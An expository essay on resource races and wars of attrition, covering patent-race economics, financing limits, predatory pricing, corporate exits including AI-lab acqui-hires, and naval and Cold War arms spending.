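B can change the length of its runway by changing how fast it spends. Suppose it has $20 billion, and spending $10 billion a year would give it a hazard rate of 20 percent, the same as A's. The best pace depends on how the hazard rate responds to spending. The following table shows B's percentage chance of winning when the hazard rate rises with the square root of spending (diminishing returns), in proportion to spending (constant returns), and with the square of spending (increasing returns).

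| B's yearly spending | Runway | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 4 years | 31% | 23% | 13% |
| $10 billion | 2 years | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| $20 billion | 1 year | 22% | 30% | 51% |

Under diminishing returns, B does better to spend slowly. Halving its spending reduces its hazard rate by only 29 percent and makes its money last twice as long. But B shouldn't slow down too much, because A keeps searching in the meantime. The best steady pace in this example is about $4 billion a year for five years.

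Under constant returns, $20 billion buys the same total amount of searching at any pace, so B should do that searching before A succeeds. Increasing returns give B another reason to hurry, because each dollar buys more searching when B spends more at once. A competitor in that position should spend all its money early, even though it will run out sooner.

Loury allowed for returns that increase at first and diminish later. For example, a laboratory might need expensive equipment before it can discover anything, but gain little from hiring its thousandth scientist. A laboratory with a fixed budget and no rival would choose the pace at which each dollar buys the most chance of discovery, but it should go somewhat faster if it has a rival.

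How fast B should spend depends on how soon A is likely to succeed. If A's hazard rate were 100 percent a year instead of 20, B's chance of winning under diminishing returns would be 12 percent at $5 billion a year, 15 percent at $10 billion and 16 percent at $20 billion. Spending slowly therefore makes sense for a poor competitor only if extra spending adds little and its rival is unlikely to succeed soon.

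### How a small lead can end a race

Most research builds on earlier work, so a competitor with money for only a short time is less likely to finish than the memoryless formula suggests. Suppose a project takes five years on average. If it requires a single lucky find, a competitor with two years' money and no rival has a 33 percent chance of finishing in time. If it requires two finds in a row, each taking two and a half years on average, the chance is 19 percent. If it requires ten in a row, each taking six months on average, one stroke of luck is no longer enough, and the chance is below 1 percent.

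When progress accumulates, a competitor can also fall behind, and it may then quit long before its money is gone. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied a race in which a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm could profit alone, but if two firms stayed to the end, each would expect a loss. They proved that the firm that starts first stays in and the other drops out at once, however small the head start. They call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

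The reasoning again uses backward induction. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile only with experience. The leader will be the first to have enough experience to profit from staying even if its rival stays too. From then on, nothing the follower does can make the leader quit, so the follower would have to quit. The follower can foresee this, so it quits rather than pay for the early, unprofitable years, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

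The follower has a reason to stay if it can leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader in progress. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this is possible when research has separate stages. Suppose two competitors must first prove a concept and then develop a product worth $100 billion. Each stage costs each competitor $10 billion a year, the hazard rate of success is 30 percent a year in the first stage and 20 percent in the second, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Reaching the second stage is worth $40 billion to a competitor with no rival left, but about $22 billion if its rival has also reached it.

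Both competitors will work on the first stage, because a 30 percent chance of $40 billion is worth $12 billion a year, more than the $10 billion cost. Once one of them proves the concept, the other has a 30 percent chance of $22 billion, which is worth less than $7 billion a year. It therefore quits at once, however much money it has left and even if it has worked on the problem for longer.

A follower can also leapfrog if its rival learns of its progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues model this by letting each firm move forward one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, a single step costs $5 billion and a double step costs $12 billion. If two firms are level with four steps to go, both take double steps and each expects to gain $26 billion. If one of them has only three steps to go, it expects to gain about $83 billion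 and the other expects to gain nothing. The follower then quits with a probability of about 96 percent, and it would certainly quit if it were two steps behind. A shorter delay gives the follower less time to catch up unnoticed, so smaller gaps are enough to make it quit.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, also found that a race may involve little competition. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and a rival can affect its behaviour only in the first stage. Who wins depends on how far each competitor has left to go, how much it values the prize, how efficiently it works and how impatient it is. A competitor that starts behind can therefore win if the other factors favour it enough.

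Followers are slower to quit when the race involves randomness. In the main model of their later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms spend more if the follower catches up. A follower that spends less tends to fall further behind, so its spending may decline for years before it quits.

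### Followers that speed up

Real followers don't always behave this way. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points to the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera Genomics was the underdog when it challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, but it completed a draft in 2000. The project had meanwhile moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Doraszelski also cites four empirical studies, published between 1973 and 1997, as evidence that lagging firms sometimes try to catch up.

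To explain this, Doraszelski used a model in which a firm's hazard rate depends on both its present effort and its stock of knowledge. The leader can ease off because its past work still gives it a chance of success, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. But if knowledge brings increasing returns, the follower may work less at first. The examples and the model are good reasons to doubt that a small lead usually decides a race, though they don't show how often followers catch up.

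Accumulated knowledge can also let a laboratory succeed after its money runs out. In one of Doraszelski's interpretations, this knowledge consists of experiments still in progress. Suppose a laboratory has a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, all of it from experiments that take a year on average to give results. If it can no longer start new experiments but can finish those under way at no cost, it still has about an 18 percent chance of success, provided no rival succeeds first.

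On the other hand, knowledge decays as staff leave. A competitor that stops for a year and then finds new money has lost only the year in a memoryless race, but in Doraszelski's model it has also lost part of what it knew. Money that arrives late therefore helps it less than the same amount would have earlier.

### Telling discouragement from exhaustion

A company that closes a research programme soon after a rival demonstrates a better prototype may have been discouraged or may have run out of money, and the closure looks the same either way. Whether the company tried to raise more money is useful evidence. What it does with an unexpected gain unconnected with the race, such as money from a lawsuit, is even better evidence. If it uses the money to restart the programme, it had probably stopped for lack of funds, but if it pays the money to its shareholders, it was probably discouraged.

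The timing of a competitor's exit is weaker evidence of its cause. In the staged race described above, a competitor quits when its rival proves the concept, while in the memoryless race it quits when its money runs out. But a rival's success may also discourage lenders, in which case the money runs out at about the same time. A gradual decline in spending is no more conclusive, because a follower may spend less either because it is losing hope of winning or because it is trying to make its remaining cash last.

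As in the war of attrition with known budgets, a competitor that quits with money left was not necessarily discouraged; its budget may have been too small. A competitor with enough money for two years of the ten-stage project may sensibly stop on the first day, even if the project would have been worth trying with enough for ten years.

### Sharing a budget among many battles

A race may also consist of many battles, such as a series of product launches, with a fixed budget to cover them all. In *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, Klumpp (2021) studied two players who fight one battle after another until one has won a set number more than the other. Money left at the end is worth nothing to either player. One of Klumpp's examples is two scooter-rental companies, run by founders who care only about winning, that enter one city after another.

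In the equilibrium, both players spend the same percentage of their remaining money on each battle. A player who starts with twice as much as the other therefore always has twice as much, and has the same chance of winning every battle. In Klumpp's main example, a player needs a lead of six battles to win the contest, and the chance of winning a battle rises with the square root of spending. The player with twice the money has a 59 percent chance of winning each battle but an 89 percent chance of winning the contest. If a lead of two battles were enough, the chance of winning the contest would be only 67 percent. A longer contest favours the richer player because luck evens out over more battles.

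The percentage that both players spend does change. With equal budgets and level scores, each spends just under 3 percent of its remaining money on the next battle, and about 9 percent when either is one win from victory. The increase is much greater if the poorer player is about to win. If it has half its rival's money, both spend about 19 percent of what they have left, and if it has a fifth, both spend more than 38 percent. A sudden rise in spending may therefore mean that the richer competitor is close to losing.

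Neither player runs out of money in this equilibrium, because each always keeps part of what it has. Klumpp derived the strategies mathematically but confirmed only numerically that they form an equilibrium. They do so only if the returns to extra spending on a battle diminish sufficiently.

The loser doesn't become discouraged either, which is unusual for a contest with many battles. Klumpp contrasts this with a 2006 model by Klumpp and Mattias Polborn, in which players can spend as much as they like but could use the money for other things. An early win creates momentum there because the player that falls behind has less reason to keep spending. Discouragement therefore seems to depend partly on what else a competitor could do with the money.

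## How investors, rescuers and buyers decide who can continue

In a capital market that works well, a competitor with a good project should never run out of money. If the project costs $500 million to finish and is then worth $800 million on average, a lender can put up the $500 million, be repaid $550 million on average, and leave both sides better off. By this argument, a competitor that runs out of money because it can't find a lender has lost because its project was bad.

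Lenders often can't tell what a project is worth, because its managers know more about it than any outsider does. Suppose half the laboratories that ask for $500 million have projects worth $800 million, half have projects worth $100 million, and lenders can't tell them apart. Even a lender who took the full value of every project it funded would get back only $450 million per loan on average, so nobody lends, and the good laboratories close along with the bad ones.

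Lenders also can't check how hard or how well borrowers work once they have the money. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) models how this hidden effort affects a patent race. Each firm pays a fixed cost to enter and then chooses its research effort. More effort raises its hazard rate of discovery, with diminishing returns. A firm that can't cover the entry cost raises the rest from investors, who only break even because they compete with one another.

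Under the best contract, the firm gives the investor all the profits from its existing products until someone makes the discovery, and all its later profits if a rival wins. If that is enough to repay the investor, the founders keep the whole value of winning, and outside money does not reduce their effort. Otherwise the investor also needs a share of the winnings. The founders then bear the whole burden of any extra effort but keep only part of what it earns, so they put in less.

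### When no contract is possible

Applying their formulas to a hypothetical drug laboratory with no other products shows how large the effect can be. A discovery would be worth $1 billion to the laboratory, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Starting the project costs $120 million, of which the founders have $20 million. Reaching a hazard rate of discovery of 20 percent a year would take about $71 million worth of effort a year, and doubling that rate would take four times as much.

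Suppose the laboratory's rivals have a combined hazard rate of 20 percent. If the founders had all the money themselves, they would choose 20 percent too. At that level of effort, an investor who supplied the missing $100 million would need 22.5 percent of the prize to break even. But founders who give up part of the prize do less research, which makes repayment less likely. The investor must then ask for a larger share, which reduces the founders' effort further. This continues until the investor takes 26 percent and the laboratory's hazard rate is 16 percent.

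Rivals' research makes outside money more expensive, because the investor gets paid only if this laboratory wins:

| Rivals' combined hazard rate | Investor's share of the prize | Laboratory's hazard rate with $100 million of outside money | Laboratory's hazard rate with its own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| 20% | 26% | 16% | 20% |
| 40% | 42% | 14% | 22% |
| Above about 46% | No contract | Does not enter | 23% or more |

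Schroth and Szalay expect a firm that depends on investors to work harder when its rivals do. The laboratory does so at first, but the investor's share grows and eventually outweighs the pressure from rivals.

Above about 46 percent, no share is large enough, because a bigger share weakens the founders' effort so much that the investor gets back less than $100 million on average. Schroth and Szalay show that their model has such a threshold in general, and that a firm with more money of its own can withstand tougher rivals. At the threshold in this example, a laboratory with its own $120 million would still expect to make about $63 million by entering. A project can therefore be worth starting for a rich competitor even when a poor one cannot finance it.

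### Evidence from drug patents

The model predicts that a firm's chance of winning rises with its own cash and falls with its rivals' cash. Schroth and Szalay tested this on US pharmaceutical patents granted from 1975 to 1999. Drugs suit the test because one patent usually protects a whole product, so filing first matters a great deal. Because firms often file several patents on one invention at once, Schroth and Szalay counted all the patents a firm filed in the same week as one race. This gave 37,283 races won by corporations, and they could match the winner to published accounts in 8,399 of them.

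Patent records don't list the losers, so Schroth and Szalay had to estimate who had taken part. For each race, they chose the four firms that owned the most important earlier patents cited by the winning patent, and ten others that were most likely to win according to a preliminary model. They then estimated how each firm's chance of winning depended on its cash, total assets and past patents. A firm might build up cash when it expects to win, so they corrected for this using its finances from two and three years earlier and facts about its rivals.

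In races for the most-cited quarter of patents between 1995 and 1999, a firm's chance of winning averaged 8 percent. An increase in cash of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms differ) would have added 4.7 percentage points to that chance. A similar increase in total assets, which a firm can pledge to lenders, would have doubled it. In races for the least-cited patents, the extra cash would have added less than one point. Before 1985, cash had a clear effect only in races for the most-cited patents.

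Research spending also rose with cash. Among firms racing for the most-cited patents, 10 percent more cash was associated with about 4 percent more research spending in the early 1990s and about 13 percent more in the late 1990s. In a companion working paper, *Innovation Races and the Strategic Role of Cash Holdings*, Schroth and Szalay link the growing importance of cash to the concentration of valuable earlier patents in fewer firms, which left the typical firm facing tougher rivals.

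The study only partly corrects for firms that save up because they expect to win, because a company with unusually good scientists probably had more cash three years earlier too. The sample also leaves out private companies and start-ups, where Schroth and Szalay would expect money to matter more. The study measures who wins, so it is good evidence that a shortage of money puts a competitor at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show how often a shortage forces a competitor to stop.

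### Making a rival's investors give up

A richer competitor can also exploit investors' doubts. In 1966 the economist Lester Telser analysed the "long purse" strategy, in which a firm with large reserves sells at a loss until a poorer one fails, and then raises its prices. But a victim with good prospects could arrange enough credit in advance to survive the price war, and a rival that knew this wouldn't start one. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan report in *Predatory Pricing* that, for this reason, economists no longer accept the simple version of the theory, except in some regulated industries.

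Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explained why a firm may be unable to get credit. Investors keep managers honest by threatening to stop funding a firm that performs badly, but this threat gives rivals a reason to hurt the firm's performance.

Suppose a laboratory needs $100 million at the start of each of two years. Each year it earns either $60 million or $300 million, with equal chances, so on average it earns more than it costs to run. The investor can't tell a good year from a bad one. If the investor always made the second loan, the laboratory would always report $60 million and keep the rest. The investor therefore lends again only if the laboratory repays $180 million after the first year. After a good year the laboratory pays, because another year is worth $120 million to it, which is its average earnings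 of $180 million less the $60 million it can't hide. After a bad year it can't pay, so it closes. On these terms the investor just breaks even.

Suppose a rival can spend $60 million on price cuts that raise the chance of a bad first year from 50 to 90 percent. The rival will earn an extra $200 million if the laboratory closes. The price cuts make closure 40 percentage points more likely, which is worth $80 million to the rival, more than they cost. An investor who anticipated the price cuts would expect to get back only $68 million of the first $100 million and wouldn't lend at all.

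The investor could instead promise a 25 percent chance of a second loan even after a bad year. That would reduce the rival's gain to $60 million, so the price cuts would no longer be profitable. But the laboratory would risk less by reporting a good year as a bad one, so it would repay at most $150 million, and the investor would lose $20 million on average. Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract balances discouraging the rival against keeping the managers honest.

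Everyone in this example can be right about the laboratory's prospects. *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, an earlier version of Bolton and Scharfstein's paper, assumes everyone knows that the victim of a price war has a business worth funding. The price war works through the victim's relationship with its creditors. In other modern theories, it works by convincing the victim that the market is poor or that its rival has low costs.

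### What a price war costs the attacker

The oldest objection to the theory of predatory pricing is that the attacker loses money too, usually more than its victim. Bolton and colleagues trace it to John McGee's 1958 study of Standard Oil. A firm that sells nine times as much as its victim loses nine dollars on a price cut for every dollar the victim loses. Even if the victim fails, someone can buy its plant cheaply and reopen it, so the attacker may never earn the money back.

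An attacker can reduce the cost of a price war by cutting prices only where the victim sells. Match monopolies in Canada and the United Kingdom launched special brands only in a new competitor's territory, and withdrew them once the competitor had left or sold out. A buyer of the failed competitor's plant may also have trouble raising money, since lenders would worry about a second price war. The attacker still needs better access to money than its victim, or its own investors may stop the price war before the victim gives up.

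It is hard to say how often such attacks happen. Bolton and colleagues cite a 1969 study by Roland Koller, who examined 23 well-documented American court cases and found seven attempts at predatory pricing, four of them successful. Richard Zerbe and Donald Cooper later found it in 27 of 40 cases. Both studies probably missed many attacks, since victims often settle or sell out before a court rules.

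Even in a well-documented attack on a competitor, the loser may not run out of money. In Sacramento, California, a new cable television company started with $6 million and a network that could serve 5,000 homes, in a market of 400,000. The existing monopoly cut its prices drastically. The newcomer signed up only a handful of customers and stopped connecting more after eight months. Its two main investors were wealthy and had a line of credit from a group of banks, but they didn't want to risk more of their own money on an unfamiliar business. Bolton and colleagues use the case to illustrate financial predation. It looks more like discouragement if the test is whether more money on ordinary terms would have kept the newcomer going, because the banks had already offered the money.

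### Sky against British Satellite Broadcasting

British satellite television was a much larger contest. Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television began broadcasting in February 1989 from Luxembourg's Astra satellites. British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB), a consortium of established companies, held the official British licence but didn't launch until April 1990, after technical problems delayed it by a year. The two services needed different dishes, so a household had to choose between them.

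Neither company looked short of money at first. In early 1990, The Christian Science Monitor's *British Rivals Fight `Star Wars'* reported that BSB had $2.15 billion in backing and that Murdoch was prepared to bear losses for five years. By late 1990, Sky was losing £2 million a week and BSB four times as much, according to Tekkiepix's *BSB how to blow a billion*.

At the end of October, BSB was about to miss a sales target and was struggling to arrange its next round of finance, as The Media Leader's *BSkyB* recounted a year later. Sky was also under severe financial pressure. The two merged on 2 November to form British Sky Broadcasting, or BSkyB. The merger was financially equal, but the new company chose Sky's satellite system and kept four of Sky's channels and only one of BSB's.

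*Resource inequality in the war of attrition* puts the cost of the contest at about £1.25 million in a footnote, but the figure should almost certainly be £1.25 billion. The two companies were together losing £11 million a week, so £1.25 million would have lasted less than a day. Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Company in U.K. Faces Hurdles* (1991) gives their combined investment as $2.4 billion, which was about £1.23 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

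BSB's owners had not run out of money, although the company's difficulty in raising it suggests they had. The Los Angeles Times article *Ailing Satellite TV Firm in Britain Seeks to Alter Costly Studio Contracts* reports that BSB put in about 70 percent of the merged company's £100 million of working capital, and that its main shareholders agreed to lend another £100 million. Together, these sums would have covered BSB's own losses for about five months. The shareholders were willing to fund a monopoly but not more months of competition. One analyst told the newspaper that there weren't enough subscribers to support both services.

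BSB had problems besides money. The economist Kay blames the way consortiums make decisions and share responsibility. BSB also had to use a transmission standard that the government had chosen, while Sky operated outside the existing broadcasting legislation, as Holden (1998) explains in *The History of the Development of British Satellite Broadcasting Policy, 1977-1992*. Sky may not have been trying to frighten off BSB's backers when it sold most of its dishes at cut prices, since any company that earns its money from monthly subscriptions has reason to do that.

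The merger of Sky and BSB reduced their weekly operating loss from £11 million to about £1.5 million within a year. In the basic war-of-attrition model, two equal rivals expect to gain nothing by fighting, so they should share the prize on the first day. Sky and BSB may have waited because each still hoped to win the whole prize. Competition law can also prevent rivals from sharing, although the British government cleared this merger within weeks.

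### How an expected rescue prolongs the contest

A competitor that runs out of money may also find someone to rescue it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" in the late 1970s to describe state-owned factories in socialist economies. When they lost money, the state usually covered the loss with subsidies, tax relief or loans they never had to repay. A competitor has a soft budget constraint if it expects someone else to pay for any overrun, and a hard one if it has to live on what it earns and can raise on ordinary terms. Managers who expect a rescue take less care over costs, even if they never need one.

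Governments rescue firms to protect jobs or military suppliers, as the United States did when it guaranteed loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. Private lenders may do so to reduce their own losses. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to a project that needs another $400 million and will then bring in $600 million. The first loan is a sunk cost, so the bank does better to lend again and lose $800 million in total than to refuse and lose $1 billion. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 how this leads firms to start projects that will never repay their cost. The bank would like to rule out a second loan in advance, but the firm's managers know that it will lend again when the time comes. In the earlier example of the two-year laboratory, the investor's threat to refuse more money was believable because a second loan would have lost it $40 million.

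Rescues can make a war of attrition longer and more wasteful. The earlier contest over a $100 billion prize cost each competitor $10 billion a year and lasted five years on average. If governments pay half of each side's costs, each competitor's quitting rate falls from 10 to 5 percent a year, the contest lasts ten years on average, and total spending doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion. The competitors still spend a combined $100 billion of their own money and still expect to gain nothing, so the longer contest uses up the entire subsidy.

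If everyone expects only one side to be rescued, that expectation can end the race early. The side expecting rescue has the larger known budget, so the other should quit at once.

### What a buyer takes over

If no rescuer appears, a competitor may close, reorganise under bankruptcy law or sell itself. Reorganisation reduces its debts, but new lenders still can't see how hard the managers work. Bolton and colleagues add that in the United States the old managers often stay in control. A sale replaces the owner and may bring in a larger budget.

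The most likely buyer of a failing laboratory is often a rival. Suppose the laboratory's staff and equipment would earn any competent owner $2 billion. A rival would earn another $1 billion from having one fewer competitor, so it could outbid everyone else. Competition authorities may block such a purchase, which gives a rival a reason to hire the staff and license the technology instead of buying the company.

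Several AI developers have left the race in this way. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, and most of its staff. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months before the deal, so it had probably not run out of money. Its founders may have realised that they couldn't raise enough to build the next generation of models. Many of its researchers carried on at Microsoft, which released models of its own in 2025.

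Adept, a start-up that built AI agents to operate ordinary software, made a similar deal with Amazon in June 2024. Amazon hired its chief executive and several other founders and licensed its technology. Adept said its original plan would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money. This case is closer to running out of resources, since the company still wanted to build the product and gave the demands of fundraising as its reason for changing course.

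In February 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with SpaceX, his rocket company. xAI was spending very heavily, and the merger put its staff, chips and models inside a company that also earned money from rocket launches and satellite internet. Musk controlled both companies, and xAI had raised $20 billion the month before, so the merger was not an exit. A rival that had estimated how long xAI's money would last from xAI's accounts alone would have had to redo the estimate.

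These deals are not a representative sample, because a laboratory that closes without a buyer attracts less attention. But they show that researchers can resume similar work within months of a company's exit. AI chips are also easy to reuse, since another developer can rent them for its own models. Much of BSB's equipment was far less useful to its successor, BSkyB, which planned to stop using BSB's satellites after two years. The satellites had cost $304 million, and one analyst estimated that converting customers' dishes could cost $76 million.

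Whether a laboratory's exit slows research depends on how much of its resources the buyer acquires and how well the buyer can use them. Suppose two equal laboratories each have a hazard rate of discovery of 20 percent a year, or 40 percent together. One closes, and the other acquires 70 percent of its staff and chips. If the rate rises in proportion to resources, the remaining laboratory reaches 34 percent, so most of the closed laboratory's contribution survives. If the rate rises only with the square root of resources, it reaches 26 percent. The loss is smaller if the two laboratories had been running the same experiments, because the duplicates added little to the chance of a discovery.

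## Whether one state can outspend another into giving up

A firm has to stop when its investors and lenders will not pay for the next step. A government can also raise taxes, print money and compel people to work for it, so it can usually pay for one more battleship if it wants one badly enough. But higher taxes can lose an election, printing money raises prices, and compulsion, though cheap for the treasury, takes workers from other jobs. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) explains that the Soviet Union could pay its conscripts far less than civilian workers because it punished deserters.

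A state's borrowing limit depends largely on what lenders believe, and nobody can tell from the state's accounts when those beliefs will change. Suppose a state owes a full year's national income, pays 3 percent interest, and has an economy growing by 4 percent a year. Leaving interest aside, it can spend 1 percent of national income more than it collects in taxes every year without its debt growing faster than its income. If lenders lose confidence and demand 6 percent as old bonds fall due, the state must eventually collect 2 percent of national income more than it spends. The difference, 3 percent of national income, is about what Britain spent on its army and navy before the First World War.

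Heavy military spending does not by itself wear a state down. Harrison points out that if the money comes out of household consumption, people are permanently poorer than they would have been, but the economy can grow as fast as before. If it comes out of investment, growth should slow only until the economy has adjusted to having less equipment. Studies of market economies have found only weak links between military spending and growth.

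In an arms race model that Harrison bases on the work of Murray Wolfson, a state can run out of resources. It must invest enough to replace worn-out equipment, let its people consume enough to stay loyal, and buy enough arms to deter its rival. Suppose investment and consumption need at least 80 percent of the state's output. If the rival has twice the output and spends 7 percent of it on arms, the state must spend 14 percent of its own output to match it. If the rival's economy grows by 3 percent a year and the state's by 2 percent, matching will take the remaining 20 percent after about 37 years. The rival could push the state to that limit immediately by raising its arms spending from 7 to 10 percent of its output.

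Harrison doubts that real limits are so sharp. Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 despite heavy bombing, and built new factories faster than the bombs destroyed old ones. A state near its limit may therefore get poorer and less popular for years before it gives up.

### The Anglo-German naval race

In its Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900, Germany planned a fleet with two-thirds as many capital ships (the largest warships) as Britain's, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, thought such a fleet would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

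In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier battleships obsolete. Dreadnoughts cost as much as 30 percent more than Britain's earlier King Edward VII class, as Ekman reports in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (2014). Germany's costs rose more, from about 24 million marks for each of its last older battleships to about 37 million for each of its first dreadnoughts. Germany also had to enlarge the Kiel Canal so that the new ships could use it.

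Some historians credit Britain with forcing costs on Germany. Ekman doubts this because Britain had the largest fleet of old ships to lose and retired 150 of them. He cites one assessment that the two countries devoted equivalent resources to modernising their navies.

Germany responded with laws that provided for three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908. After a public panic in 1909, Britain ordered eight in a single year. To pay for these ships and for new old-age pensions, the chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, proposed the People's Budget, which raised income tax and death duties, added a supertax on the highest incomes, and taxed land. The House of Lords rejected it, which forced an election. The government stayed in office, and the Lords passed the budget in April 1910.

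The German government had a much narrower tax base. It depended mainly on customs duties and taxes on goods, because the empire's member states kept the income tax. In 1909 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, wanted to raise about 500 million marks more a year, partly from a wider inheritance tax. Conservative landowners and the Catholic Centre Party defeated the inheritance tax by eight votes. Parliament instead raised most of the money chiefly from taxes on goods, and Bülow resigned.

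1914-1918-online concludes that Germany could not hope to match Britain's response, and that political obstacles made it harder and harder to pay for the ships. But Germany could still raise more money. Its military spending took only about 4 percent of national income. In 1913 the parliament elected the year before, with the Social Democrats as its largest party, agreed to a one-time direct tax on wealth, meant to raise about a billion marks for a larger army. The Kaiser had predicted this in December 1912. He said that the people knew an unsuccessful war would cost them far more than a tax, according to an article by the historian Niall Ferguson excerpted in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*.

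A rough calculation suggests why Germany didn't spend that money on ships. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany with 26. Germany needed 30 to reach its target of two-thirds of the British number. Four more ships would have cost about 200 million marks, a fifth of the army levy. But in 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, had announced that Britain would build two ships for every one Germany added to its programme. Four more German ships would have meant eight more British ones, leaving Germany with 30 against 53 and no closer to its target.

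Germany was therefore discouraged at sea, and its priorities also changed. France and Russia were strengthening their armies, and only the German army could defend the country against them. Tirpitz would certainly have built more ships with more money, but the competitor was the German state, which preferred to spend on soldiers. The tax system still mattered, since a government that could tax wealth more easily might have paid for both ships and soldiers and tested whether Churchill meant what he said.

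Germany was only one reason for Britain's naval spending. British planners worried more about France and Russia until after 1906, and many historians of the Royal Navy now think the race with Germany influenced British policy less than was once believed.

### The 1922 treaty and what undid it

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into another battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. The United States was building 16 capital ships under a 1916 programme. Japan planned a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers, and by 1921 its navy accounted for nearly a third of central government spending. Britain had large war debts but still ordered four huge battle cruisers. The United States could have outbuilt both rivals, but Congress was becoming less willing to fund the ships.

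In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships if Britain and Japan scrapped 36 between them. The treaty signed the following February allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. With a few exceptions, the signatories agreed not to start building new capital ships for ten years.

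Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers had read a telegram from Tokyo allowing its negotiators to accept 60 if they had to, so Hughes knew he could hold out for 60. The head of the Japanese delegation, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, was already convinced that his country couldn't afford the race. He reasoned that Japan would need to borrow abroad to fight the United States, and that only the United States could lend so much.

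The three navies came close to dividing the prize at the start, as equal rivals in a war of attrition should. Agreement was easier because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each country could check that the others were complying. None of them had run out of resources. Japan was closest to its limit, while the richest country stopped because its voters and legislators preferred to save the money.

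The treaty limited the size of cruisers, which are smaller warships, but not their number, so the navies began competing to build those instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too, but many Japanese officers resented being held to a lower ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

By then money was also less of a restraint on Japan. From 1932 its finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, had the central bank buy government bonds, which helped the economy out of the Depression and paid for larger armed forces. Once the economy recovered, he feared inflation and tried to hold military spending down. Rebel army officers murdered him in February 1936. Japan was no richer after his death, but without him to enforce the limit, later governments let the military budget grow much faster.

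### The Soviet Moon rocket

The Soviet programme to land people on the Moon shows how a shortage can damage a competitor long before the money runs out. Soviet leaders approved a landing only in August 1964, more than three years after President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to one, and they divided the work among rival design bureaus.

The N1, a rocket designed by Sergei Korolev's bureau, had 30 engines in its first stage. If each engine worked 99 percent of the time, all 30 would work on only 74 percent of flights. The rocket could lose a few engines and still fly, provided its control system shut down the right ones. Korolev decided not to build a stand for firing the whole first stage on the ground, because it would have taken too much time and money. The early engines could fire only once, so engineers tested two out of each batch of six and installed the other four. NASA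 fired the complete first stage of its Saturn V on the ground before flying it.

All four N1 launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed before the first stage had finished burning. One rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. A ground test would probably have exposed some of the faults in the engines and control system, but it would not have revealed the in-flight interaction between the exhaust and surrounding air that helped make the third rocket roll out of control.

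The Soviet Union stopped the N1 programme in 1974, when two rockets with better engines were nearly ready. The Americans had already landed on the Moon, and the Soviet state still had money for large rockets. It later developed the Energiya launcher and the Buran shuttle, which Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* counts among its most expensive programmes. The N1 therefore lost to a rival's breakthrough, though its designers might have done better with an earlier start and a larger budget.

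### What the Soviet Union spent

The best-known claim of fiscal exhaustion is that American military spending bankrupted the Soviet Union. Testing it requires knowing how much the Soviet Union spent on its military, and nobody is sure. Harrison compares estimates for 1980 that range from 2.8 to 17.3 percent of gross national product, a measure of total output. The lowest figure comes from the published Soviet budget, which Harrison calls a transparent lie. Figures the Soviet government released in 1989 imply about 8 percent, and most Western estimates lie between 13 and 17 percent.

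The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) counted Soviet weapons and troops, worked out what each would cost in dollars, and converted many of the totals into roubles. Other researchers started from the published output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted what civilians were known to have received, and assumed the armed forces got the rest. That method magnifies small errors. If output is 100 and civilian deliveries are 80, a 5 percent error in the civilian figure changes the military remainder by 20 percent.

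In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet military's share of GNP in the early 1970s from less than 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, attributes about 90 percent of the increase in the rouble figures to better information about prices. The agency had found that each weapon cost the Soviet economy more than it had thought, not that there were many more weapons, so the Soviet Union looked more heavily burdened but no stronger.

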